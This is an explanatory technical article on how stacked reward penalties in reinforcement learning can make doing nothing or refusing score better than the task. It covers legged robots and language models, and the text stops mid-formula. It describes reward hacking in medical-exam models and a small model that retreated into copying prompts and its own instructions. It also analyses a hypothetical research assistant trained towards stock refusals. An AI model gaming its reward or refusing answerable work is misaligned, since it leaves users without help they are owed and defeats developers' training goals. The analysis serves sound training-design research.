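# How Stacked Penalties Can Cancel the Behaviour They Are Meant to Preserve in AI Training and Deployment

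## How rewards and penalties are combined in training

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule grades what a computer system does, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it in the later stages of training, and the score often covers more than whether the answer was right. When a model shows a fault, such as rambling or citing a source that doesn't exist, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score wherever the fault appears. New faults keep turning up, so the penalties accumulate. Even if each penalty works when tested alone, together they can make refusing, guessing, hiding the fault or doing nothing score better than doing the task.

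Something similar happens after training, when developers put safety filters around a model before the public uses it. A safety filter is a separate program, often a small classifier model, that reads the user's request, the model's draft answer or an action the model is about to take, and estimates how dangerous it is. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter blocks it without changing the model. A threshold low enough to catch most dangerous requests will usually catch some innocent ones too. For example, a parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed uses much the same words as someone who wants to make the gas. A harmless request that gets no answer is a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. The user can't tell which happened, but the developer has to fix the two problems in different places.

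### Agent, policy, reward and return

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard terms. The agent is whatever acts, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions (in practice, usually to probabilities of actions). The reward is a number the agent receives for what it did. In the paper's navigation example, the reward is +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, so a shorter route to the goal gives a higher total reward.

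Training does not maximise the reward of any one step. It maximises the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29, and with γ = 1 it counts in full. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

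For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds one token, or word fragment. The reward usually comes once, at the end, when a checking program or a second model grades the whole answer. A single grade is hard to learn from, since 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. So developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt and compare the grades.

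*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contains a compact statement of one common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers, the scorer gives each a reward r, and each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

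*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which five answers to a maths problem each get a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the group mean is 0.6. Three answers are therefore right and two wrong, and the formula gives the right ones an advantage of about +0.82 and the wrong ones about −1.22. If all five were right, or all five wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

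Some teams skip dividing by the spread, a step that *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) treats as optional. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that researches questions by searching the web and inspecting images. They only subtract the average of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. Rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 then give advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and a gap of 0.02 gives +0.02 and −0.02. Dividing by the spread would turn both pairs into +1 and −1. Either way, only differences within the group count, so group comparison can hide a penalty that applies equally to every answer.

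### The composite reward

Penalties enter through r. The usual recipe is a composite reward, a single training score that combines a task reward with several penalties:

R = task reward − (w₁ × fault₁ + w₂ × fault₂ + …)

Each product in the bracket is a penalty term, an amount that the scorer subtracts when it detects a specified fault. The weight w sets how heavily the fault is penalised. Many recipes also add one or two bonuses.

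Tai and colleagues publish their reward formula with all its coefficients. A judge model grades the final answer from 0 to 1. The scorer then subtracts 0.10 for each of four faults: giving up after fewer than three tool calls, using up a turn's text budget without an action or a correct answer, repeating stalling phrases, and repeating searches. It adds 0.10 when the agent reached a fully correct answer without an instruction forcing it to use a tool. So a half-right answer with repeated searches and no other fault gets 0.4. The first three penalties apply only to failed attempts, while the penalty for repeated searches also applies to correct answers. The total can't drop below zero, and any attempt with two tool calls in one round gets zero.

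Other recipes weight rewards and penalties quite differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), the research reward is 0.7 times a rubric score plus 0.1 each for citations, format and searching, and the code includes a length penalty that is off by default. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 for looping and 0.5 for a missing answer format, where the top score is 1. In *WebSeer* (2025), a search agent's penalty for excess length alone can be as large as the reward for a perfect answer. When penalties are this large, a few of them can add up to more than the reward.

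A composite reward can rise because the model solves more tasks or because it incurs fewer penalties. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives the training scores of a knowledge-work model before and after penalties were subtracted. Over the run, the score before penalties rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, and the score after penalties, which training optimised, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. Penalties therefore took off 10.4 points at the start and 0.1 at the end, so about half of the gain in the optimised score came from avoiding penalties and the rest from solving more tasks. The averages leave out overlong attempts, so they are probably a little high. The penalties worked as their designers hoped, since the faults nearly disappeared while the task score rose.

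### One fault at a time

Published recipes suggest that teams start with few reward terms and add more in response to the behaviour they see. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a search agent whose reward had no terms for behaviour. The agent issued many near-identical queries without becoming more accurate, and an efficiency term is the obvious response. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that left long stretches of reasoning in code comments and collapsed to using only the terminal. Its developers monitor training for new behaviours and add rewards as needed. *SENTINEL* (2026) uses separate penalties for repeated tool calls, long reasoning and malformed calls. Its developers added them after seeing degenerate tool use in their own runs.

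The training procedure in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training. In a creative-writing task, it added a penalty at step 55 of 200 on dialogue that reads like a philosophical treatise. In a clinical-counselling task, it added a penalty at step 57 on over-elaborate reasons for suggesting tools. It also removed some penalties and later restored them.

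Penalties also tend to be tested one at a time. *ToolSciVer* (2026) tested a finer-grained penalty for bad tool calls by comparing two versions that differed only in that penalty, with the same model, data and reward weights. Training was smoother with the finer-grained one. This is good experimental practice because it isolates the effect of one term. But the result was obtained with one particular set of other weights, and adding another penalty later changes that set.

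There is some evidence that designers also think too locally within a single reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study in which experts designing rewards tended to weigh how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm optimises the cumulative reward. They ended up with rewards that specified the wrong task.

### A research assistant, and the reply that costs nothing

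A hypothetical assistant, similar to the agent that Tai and colleagues trained, receives a question, searches the web, opens pages and writes an answer. Its developers use a judge that gives a reward of up to 1 for a correct answer supported by its sources. Over several months, they add four penalties.

| Penalty | What the scorer charges for | What the developers had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens beyond a set budget | Padded answers |
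| Unsupported claims | Statements with no source behind them | Invented citations |
| Tone | Wording that a judge model finds curt or preachy | Complaints from test users |
| Failed tool calls | Searches and page requests that return an error | Malformed requests |

The target behaviour is what the designers want the system to keep doing. Here, the system should search, read, answer at the length the question needs, cite its sources and admit what they leave open. Doing this carries some risk of every penalty in the table. A dead link counts as a failed tool call, an inference that joins two sources may look unsupported, and the judge may rate a plain correction of the user's mistake as curt.

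The null behaviour is the cheapest way to avoid penalties without doing the task. A robot learning to walk can stand still. The research assistant can reply, to everything, that it could not find enough reliable information. That is one polite sentence with no factual claims about the topic and no tool calls, so it earns nothing and loses nothing. (The same sentence is sometimes the correct answer, which makes it awkward to punish. Tai and colleagues' charge for giving up early is an attempt.)

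### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

One kind of added reward can provably be stacked without harm. It came out of work on reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Shaping can go wrong in a well-known way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point. In Klassen's toy version, each step has a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step towards the goal and a step back total −2 without the bonus and +1 with it, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them forever.

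Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attached the extra reward to states instead of moves. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from s to s′ then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In the toy version, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3. These cancel over the loop, so its net reward is −2 again.

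The reason it works in general is a short piece of algebra. Add up the discounted F over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, … and stops at s_N. Every state in between contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, at the same power of γ. These cancel, and the sum telescopes to

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for all attempts from the same start, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The other term depends on where the attempt stops. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, it shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, it can change which attempt ranks highest, as Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes them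 worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the end state with no reward ranks higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99. His condition is that the potential must be zero at the state where an attempt stops. Every attempt then receives the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change.

The sum of two such terms, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂, is γ(Φ₁ + Φ₂)(s′) − (Φ₁ + Φ₂)(s), which is again a potential-based term, with potential Φ₁ + Φ₂. The same holds for weighted sums. A developer can therefore add any number of these terms without changing which policy is best, even if the potentials are poor guides to which states are promising. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a term makes the same updates as one without it that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. A bad potential therefore has the same effect as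 bad initial estimates. It can slow training, and the result doesn't guarantee that any particular run will find the best policy.

The research assistant's length penalty nearly fits this form. If γ = 1 and Φ is −0.001 times the number of tokens so far, each new token changes the reward by −0.001, exactly as the length penalty does. But the potential must be zero at the end, so the last step adds back everything that was subtracted. An 800-token answer, for example, loses 0.8 along the way and regains 0.8 at the end. An ordinary length penalty is never added back, so a longer answer loses more reward in total, which is how the penalty discourages length.

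Ordinary penalties therefore change the objective on purpose. *Length Value Model* (2026) makes this distinction for language models by contrasting a direct length penalty with a potential based on the predicted remaining length, but it supports the distinction with a conceptual argument, not training runs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have language models write reward code for grid puzzles. They state that these rewards, which may include penalties for stagnation, are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

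Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. A modest length penalty could still leave the assistant's target behaviour on top, and a test of that penalty alone would show this, but the result depends on the particular numbers. Testing four ordinary penalties separately therefore doesn't show what their sum will do, even if each passes. A developer who adds a fifth potential-based term to four others doesn't need to check the best policy again.

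## When penalties together outweigh the reward

For each question, the hypothetical research assistant can either do the work or send a stock reply that incurs no penalty. The target behaviour survives the stacked penalties only if doing the work scores higher.

### Reward margin and penalty load

Let T be the average task reward of the target behaviour and P the average amount it loses to penalties. Let T₀ and P₀ be the same two quantities for the null behaviour. The target behaviour scores higher when

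T − P > T₀ − P₀

which is the same as

T − T₀ > P − P₀

The left side is the reward margin, meaning how much more task reward the target behaviour earns than the null behaviour. The right side is the penalty load, meaning how much more the target behaviour is expected to lose in penalties. The target behaviour survives only if the margin is larger than the load. Each penalty adds its size times how often it fires to P, so a penalty of 0.5 that fires on one attempt in ten adds 0.05.

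Only the differences in reward and penalty between the two behaviours matter, so a penalty that applies equally to both has no effect on which scores higher. A behaviour with a total of −0.2 still beats a null behaviour that scores −0.5. But an honest attempt that nets 0.1 loses if the judge gives 0.2 for a polite admission of failure. With no task reward, the margin is zero, so any extra penalty on the wanted behaviour makes it score lower than the null behaviour. This fits the experiments on a training method called RLVP, in which every run with penalties alone fell to zero success.

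Suppose a good answer earns 1 and the stock reply earns 0. The developers add four penalties of 0.3, each of which always fires on a good answer and never on the stock reply. The good answer is worth 0.7 after one penalty, 0.4 after two, 0.1 after three and −0.2 after four, at which point the stock reply scores higher. A team that tests each penalty separately against a penalty-free baseline would miss the problem, because a good answer that loses 0.3 still beats the stock reply by 0.7. A team that keeps adding penalties to the same recipe would see the problem only after adding the fourth and would probably blame that one, though removing any of the other three would work just as well.

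Some designers set a minimum for the total score, which Tai and colleagues put at zero. With that minimum, the good answer with four penalties would score 0 instead of −0.2 and tie with the stock reply. Training would no longer discourage good answers, but it wouldn't encourage them either.

The target behaviour also has to score higher than every alternative, including those that are only partly lazy. Suppose careful research earns 1 and loses 0.6 to penalties, while a short, vague answer after a single search earns 0.6 and loses 0.1. The vague answer scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4, although both beat the stock reply. Stacked penalties can therefore lower the quality of the work well before they stop it entirely.

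### The effect of skill

The illustration assumed that every attempt succeeds. Now suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, a success earns R, a failure earns nothing, and every attempt loses L to penalties whether it succeeds or not. The null behaviour again scores 0. An attempt is then worth, on average,

pR − L

and trying beats not trying only if p is larger than L/R. With R = 1 and L = 0.3, the threshold is 30%. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time loses 0.2 per attempt, so training steers it towards not trying. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time gains 0.6 per attempt and carries on, under exactly the same reward.

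Each new penalty raises the threshold. If each penalty is 0.1 and always applies, the threshold is 10% with one penalty and 40% with four. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would be above the threshold with any one or two of them, but below it with three. Testing a penalty alone can also mislead because the result depends on how good the model was at the time and how hard the test questions were.

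A policy that is new to a task can improve only by attempting it. When its attempts score worse than the stock reply, training makes them rarer, which gives the policy less to learn from, and its success rate p does not improve. This is the inaction trap, in which training settles on the null behaviour because acting is penalised more than it is rewarded. This can happen even when a skilled policy would score best by attempting the task. In that case the penalties L are smaller than the reward R, and the designers can keep the reward but hold the penalties back until the policy has learnt the task. If L is larger than R, even a perfect policy loses by trying, so the reward has to change.

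Skill usually lowers L as well, since a better policy makes fewer of the mistakes that the penalties target. This happened in the knowledge-work run in *K2-Horizon*. The model was already good enough that trying scored better than not trying, so it kept trying, and the mistakes went away.

The success probability also varies from question to question. If a model can roughly tell which questions it will get wrong, four penalties that total 0.3 train it to attempt the questions where its chance of success is above 30% and decline the rest. This might even be desirable for a research assistant, since wrong answers do harm. But the developers didn't choose that threshold; it is the sum of their four penalties and will change the next time someone adjusts one of them.

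Long tasks make the comparison worse, because the reward tends to arrive at the end and the penalties arrive along the way. Suppose (again with invented numbers) a task takes 100 steps, each step incurs a penalty of 0.008, and finishing earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, doing the task nets 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward is worth only 0.37 at the start and the penalties add up to 0.51, so the task nets −0.14 and is no longer worth starting.

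*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) deals with a version of this problem in a legged robot that has to reach a target position within a time limit. The robot receives the task reward only at the end of the attempt, while penalties apply throughout and are larger when it walks. To counterbalance discounting, the paper adds a small penalty for waiting while still far from the target. In the terms above, this raises P₀ and so reduces the load.

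### Robots that stand still

The clearest examples of the inaction trap come from robotics. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation and then ran it outdoors on sand, mud and hiking trails. Their reward has ten terms. One rewards forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second, and the other nine penalise sideways movement and turning, mechanical work, hard footfalls, abrupt changes in torque, large actions, fast joints, tilting, bouncing and slipping feet. A robot that stands still gets nothing from the speed term but incurs almost no penalties.

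When Kumar and colleagues trained the robot with this reward from the start, it learnt to stay in place, which they attributed to the penalties on joint movement. They fixed this by starting with very small penalty weights and raising them on a fixed schedule, an approach they credit to Hwangbo and colleagues' 2019 work. The resulting policy walked well enough to be used outside the simulator without further tuning.

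Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) looked at the same failure more closely in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their small four-legged robot has to follow a commanded velocity. Its reward for doing so is a constant times e^(−d²), where d is the gap between the commanded and the actual velocity. They subtract eight weighted penalties from this reward, covering foot clearance, foot slip, body tilt, vertical speed, joint angles, power loss and two measures of jerkiness. They observed that the robot may learn to ignore the velocity reward and stand still, because standing still keeps several of the penalties low at once.

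The shape of the velocity reward probably made this easier. By their formula, a robot that stands still when commanded to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second has d = 0.5 and still collects e^(−0.25), or 78% of the maximum, which leaves only 22% to gain by walking perfectly. At 1.5 metres per second, the fastest forward command in their training, standing still collects about 11%. Standing still therefore scored well on slow commands before any penalties were applied, and fairly modest penalties would have been enough to make it score better than walking.

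Aractingi and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training, and compared this schedule with other setups in simulation, running each three times. The runs with the schedule ended with the highest average reward and varied little. Runs without a schedule learnt more slowly, varied more and ended with a lower reward. The team's plots of the separate terms showed that these runs kept their penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Runs with the velocity reward alone followed the command very well but did nothing to limit the behaviour the penalties were meant to discourage.

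The factor ends at 1, so the penalties are at full strength by the end. The scheduled runs scored better at that point, so walking was the better policy under the complete reward, and the unscheduled runs failed to reach it. In this simpler form of the problem, the penalties' weights were acceptable but their timing was wrong.

Another setup used the penalty schedule but put the robot on rough ground from the start instead of near the end. The robot also kept its penalties low and followed the command poorly. The success-probability argument predicts this, because rough ground lowers p while the penalties stay the same.

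In the same work, the team tested increasing weights on the power-loss penalty while leaving the other penalties in place. They commanded each policy to run forwards at 1.5 metres per second for five seconds.

| Weight on power loss | Power used (watts) | Velocity error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

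As the penalty's weight increases, the robot uses less power but becomes less accurate. Aractingi and colleagues think a weight of 3 or 4 is attractive because it saves more than 30% of the power with a somewhat larger error, and they report that training fails above 10. The penalty therefore made performance steadily worse over a wide range of weights before the behaviour broke down, and a developer who looks only for collapse would miss this decline. The point at which training fails also depends on the weights of the other seven penalties, which had already reduced the margin.

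Difficulty also matters in *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025), a later paper describing a controller that corrects motions learnt on flat ground so that they work on rough terrain. Training penalises large corrections, and the paper compares six policies trained with penalty weights between 0 and 100. All six succeeded on nearly flat terrain, but with weights above 10 the robot handled high steps and steep slopes less efficiently, which a test on easy ground alone would have missed. With a weight below 0.001, the corrections could grow without limit and the gait stopped resembling the original motions.

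Standing still remains a problem. According to *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a policy trained from scratch on the hardest terrains, such as stepping stones and balance beams, tends to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. A fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned, which acts like a large penalty on trying. Designers commonly fix this by rewarding the robot for reaching a position, but this robot can't measure its position. Its designers instead added a bonus for staying within a loose band around the commanded speed, which lets the robot slow down to climb without losing reward.

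Meanwhile, the stacks have grown. *Shape Your Body* (2026) has four positive terms and 19 penalties, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that changes over training. Schedules of this kind are now common. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises all the penalty weights linearly from zero and reports that this makes training less sensitive to their exact values. *GeCCo* (2025) ties the penalties to the robot's skill. Their scale starts at zero and grows with a difficulty level, which goes up when the robot completes at least ten stages of its task in an attempt and down when it completes fewer than five.

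It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. A robot controller usually starts with random movements and a success rate near zero, which makes it especially vulnerable to the trap. A language model has already learnt a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, and it can often do part of the task from the start. The null behaviour also has to be easy to find. For a robot it always is, but a language model will find the stock reply only if it sometimes produces one.

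### A small model that learnt to play safe

The same thing seems to have happened to a language model that Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe in *RLNVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model with about half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. Publishing every draft would be impractical, so their scorer compares each draft with real people's past posts. It multiplies the draft's similarity to each past post by that post's success, and the highest product is the reward. Success is measured by reposts, replies and likes relative to what the post's author normally gets. Rewards typically fell between 0.1 and 0.8. The model wrote eight drafts per article, and training compared them with one another.

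Their first run lasted 347 steps and went through three phases:

- Up to about step 80, the eight drafts were varied and their rewards ranged widely, from 0.21 to 0.48 in the batch that the paper gives as an example.
- Between steps 80 and 100, the drafts grew alike, and the example rewards lie between 0.35 and 0.38.
- After step 100, all eight drafts were the same bare line with the article's title and its link.

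Krishnan and Evans explain the last phase by penalty avoidance, together with the fact that identical drafts get identical scores, which leaves group comparison with nothing to learn from. Their example batches suggest something further. The eight varied rewards average 0.364 and the eight similar ones average 0.360. If those batches are typical, the dull drafts earned about as much as the inventive ones, so the reward margin was close to zero and even a slight load could have decided the matter. (These are two batches out of a few hundred, and the paper doesn't state whether the rewards include penalties.)

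Krishnan and Evans responded by adding more penalties. The scorer already had one for echoing the prompt, and they added another for when the eight drafts were too similar in meaning. The drafts then differed from each other, but each one repeated the same phrase or hashtag, so the researchers also penalised repeated phrases of three or four words and obvious patterns such as a string of identical tokens. At some point the model also began to output its own instructions instead of a post. Krishnan and Evans attribute this partly to the penalties and partly to the model having seen the same formal instructions in every training example.

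They describe a model that retreated into copying, echoing first the prompt, then the instructions, then any familiar text. They attribute this to the fact that any creative draft risked several penalties at once, which made copying simple text the safest strategy. They report that cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. As a general rule, they suggest that the largest possible sum of penalties should stay under half of the typical positive reward.

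The diagnosis restates the penalty-load argument and is plausible. But the evidence is thinner than the account makes it seem, and the numbers are inconsistent with each other.

The paper lists five penalties that could apply at once: 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing, 0.1 for lack of diversity, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for detected patterns and 0.2 for empty responses. These add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, yet the paper gives the total as "up to" 0.85. It presents this as the total that overwhelmed the reward, but a few lines later it also gives 0.85 as the total after the repair, down from 2.8.

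The listed penalties are probably the reduced ones, and the harmful stack was about three times as large, which would reconcile most of this. The drop from 2.8 to 0.85 is a 70% cut, within the stated range of 60–75%, and the paper's training settings also give the same values for echoing, diversity, repetition and patterns. If so, the original total was 3.5 times the best reward a draft would normally get, which would make the collapse unsurprising. But this is a guess about which numbers belong to which run.

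The rule about half of the reward is no better supported. Typical rewards are 0.1 to 0.8, so half is between 0.05 and 0.4, and the repaired stack of 0.85 is more than double even the higher figure. Krishnan and Evans report that training worked anyway, and they did not test the rule by trying several ratios.

The rule also limits the largest possible sum of penalties, but the average sum matters more, since some penalties rarely apply together. A draft can hardly be both empty and repetitive, for example. The rule also ignores how often the model succeeds. If the reward is 1 and penalties totalling 0.5 always apply, the stack is right at the rule's limit, yet a model that succeeds once in ten attempts loses 0.4 per attempt on average. Half the reward might be a sensible starting limit, but meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stack to work.

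Timing also weakens the case. The best-documented part is the collapse in the 347-step run, but that happened before the diversity and repetition penalties existed, so the full stack can't have caused it. The stack is supposed to have caused the later retreat into echoing, but the paper gives no step counts or reward figures for that.

At around the same time, Krishnan and Evans also rewrote the instructions in a more direct style, varied the prompts, adopted a more stable way of computing advantages and sometimes added a phase of training on harder examples. On six prompts, the share of posts with significant repetition fell from 28% with the untrained model to 17% with a later one, and they call these results preliminary. No run differs only in the size of the penalties, and they list experiments that switch off one component at a time as future work.

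Two people observed one tiny model while fixing problems as they came up, so the case can't show that stacking penalties caused the model to copy. It is still a useful example of what penalty avoidance looks like in text, where copying turned out to be the safe option and no draft needed to refuse anything.

### Two stacks that held

Other teams have combined several penalties without a collapse. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They wanted to stop two kinds of reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Some responses gave the answer straight away in the space reserved for reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside that space, against the instructions.

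The task reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. Two penalties reduce this reward. The first is 0.5 times a score for how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and it applies only when the resemblance passes a threshold. The second applies when too much text comes before the reasoning, and it is 0.3 times a fixed amount whose value isn't specified. If that amount is 1, a correct, well-formatted response with both faults loses up to 0.8 of its reward of 1.

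They trained each model on 1,000 questions and tested it on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 from a broader health benchmark. They compared the results with those of the same models trained without the penalties.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Hacking rate without | Hacking rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, exam questions | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
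| Llama, broader health | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, exam questions | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, broader health | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |

On the exam questions, both models hacked less and were at least as accurate. On the broader benchmark, Qwen hacked less at the same accuracy, while Llama got slightly worse on both counts. With 200 questions, chance alone moves an accuracy by three or four points, so the fall from 20% to 15% and the rise from 34% to 40% could both be noise. Tarek and Beheshti also report very wide spreads for Qwen (40% plus or minus 30 points, for example). The penalties reduced hacking in three of four comparisons and no large loss of accuracy shows up, but small losses could easily go undetected in data like these. The accuracies are also low, never exceeding 20% on the broader benchmark.

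The condition at the start of this section may explain why nothing collapsed. Both penalties fall on shortcuts. A model that reasons in the right place and then answers can avoid them entirely, while the lazy response, which states an answer without reasoning, is penalised. The penalty load, which is the target behaviour's penalties minus the lazy response's, is therefore negative. The penalties widen the gap in favour of the target behaviour, so their size hardly matters. The research assistant's four penalties are different, because careful research runs into dead links and produces long answers more often than a stock reply does.

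A model that refuses to pick an option also earns no more than one that guesses, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The easiest way to avoid penalties is then to do some reasoning and guess, which is close to the target behaviour and can improve with training.

The second example is *ToolSciVer*, whose graded penalty for bad tool calls gave smoother training than a coarser one. The task is to decide whether a table, chart or figure from a scientific paper supports a claim, and the model can call tools that read a table row, convert a chart to text or zoom in on part of an image. A correct answer earns 1 and good format earns up to 0.1. The scorer deducts 0.2 for the first malformed call and 0.3 for the first failed one, with smaller deductions for repeats. It deducts a further 0.4 when a response with tool errors also ends without a valid answer. The total deduction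 can't exceed 1.5.

The scorer multiplies those penalties by 0.1 before subtracting them, so one failed call lowers the reward by 0.03 and the worst possible sequence lowers it by 0.15. A separate penalty for excess length subtracts at most 0.1. Together, these penalties can subtract up to 0.25 from a response that might score 1.1, and the typical loss is much smaller.

The results allow a rough estimate of margin and load. On figures with several panels, about half of the trained model's tool calls failed, so each call lowered the reward by 0.01 to 0.015 on average, provided the response still ended properly. The trained model's accuracy on those figures was 7.2 points higher than the untrained model's without tools, which added about 0.07 to the reward. Some of that gain must come from better reasoning rather than the tools, so the margin for calling a tool is smaller than 0.07. Even so,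 the load would have to be several times larger to discourage calls.

*ToolSciVer* has another term that discourages unnecessary calls by scaling down the reward. If some response in the group answers correctly without tools, a correct response that made one call keeps 90% of its reward, and one that made five calls keeps half. A response that earns no reward loses nothing, so the average penalty is small for a model that still fails most of the time. A fixed subtraction would take as much from that model as from one that usually succeeds.

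A controlled comparison tested a 4-billion-parameter model with and without this term. With the term, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on the other. Tool calls per question fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and responses were about half as long. The model still used tools, but the test prompt encouraged it to.

The trained models beat the untrained ones without tools on both benchmarks, for all five open models the team tried. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 70.1% to 81.2% on the first benchmark and from 61.0% to 78.6% on the second. But with a 9-billion-parameter model, a competing tool-training recipe reached 84.4% on the first benchmark, compared with the team's 80.0%.

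The models got better at the task with the whole stack in place, so performance held in the sense that matters to a user. The effect of the subtracted penalties is less clear, because the comparison of graded and coarse penalties relies on training curves and gives no accuracy figures, and both versions had tool penalties. Without those penalties, accuracy might have been higher or lower, but the difference would probably have been small, since the penalty for a failed call was 0.03 and the reward for a correct answer was 1.

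## When penalties overlap or pull against each other

Comparing the reward margin with the penalty load requires only the total that each behaviour loses. That total can be wrong even when every penalty is a sensible size, because several penalties may apply to the same fault, or one may discourage what another encourages.

### One fault, three charges

Suppose the hypothetical research assistant tries to open a web page, gets an error and cites the page anyway. The failed call carries a penalty of 0.3. The judge that looks for unsupported claims finds no support for the citation and subtracts another 0.3. The developers have since added a checker that follows every link in the final answer, and it subtracts 0.3 as well. The penalties now total 0.9, which nobody chose, although whoever set each weight thought a fault like this deserved 0.3.

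The average penalty doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose each detector fires on 10 answers in every 100. If the three respond to unrelated faults and never fire together, 30 answers lose 0.3 each. If they all respond to one fault, 10 answers lose 0.9 each. The average loss is 0.09 per answer either way, but in the second case a single fault costs three times as much. In general, the price of any feature of an answer is

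w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

where w is a detector's penalty and q is how much more often that detector fires when the feature is present. Detectors with a common trigger are correlated, and their terms in this sum are all large for the same feature.

A large penalty does harm when good work also has the penalised feature, and careful research sometimes triggers the same detectors as fabrication. Suppose that an inference joining two sources adds 0.5 to the grade, and that each detector wrongly flags it as an unsupported claim 60% of the time, subtracting 0.3 when it does. One detector then lowers the grade by 0.18 on average and two lower it by 0.36, so including the inference still raises the grade overall. Three lower it by 0.54, so training will remove such inferences from the answers.

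Overlap like this is easy to create because developers tend to add a detector for each new complaint, and several complaints may describe the same fault. If the detectors are all judge prompts for the same language model, they probably share false alarms too. The main grade can also penalise the same fault. The research assistant's judge gives full marks only to answers supported by their sources, so an unsupported claim lowers the task reward before any separate penalty applies.

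Some penalties in Krishnan and Evans's stack for social media posts probably overlapped. A draft that repeats one word many times would presumably trigger both the repetition penalty and the pattern penalty and lose 0.35 to 0.4, nearly half of a very good draft's reward. Published recipes seldom report how often two penalties apply to the same answer, so it is hard to know how common this is. In *ToolSciVer*, the designers deliberately added an extra deduction for the combination of tool errors and no valid answer.

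### Wrong answers and refusals

Now suppose the research assistant makes confident false claims, and its developers penalise wrong answers. The false claims become rarer, but the assistant starts to decline questions it could have answered. Users complain, so the developers add a penalty for refusing.

Let p be the chance that the assistant's best answer is right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses w, and an abstention (a reply such as "I don't know") loses a. Answering is then worth, on average,

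p − (1 − p)w

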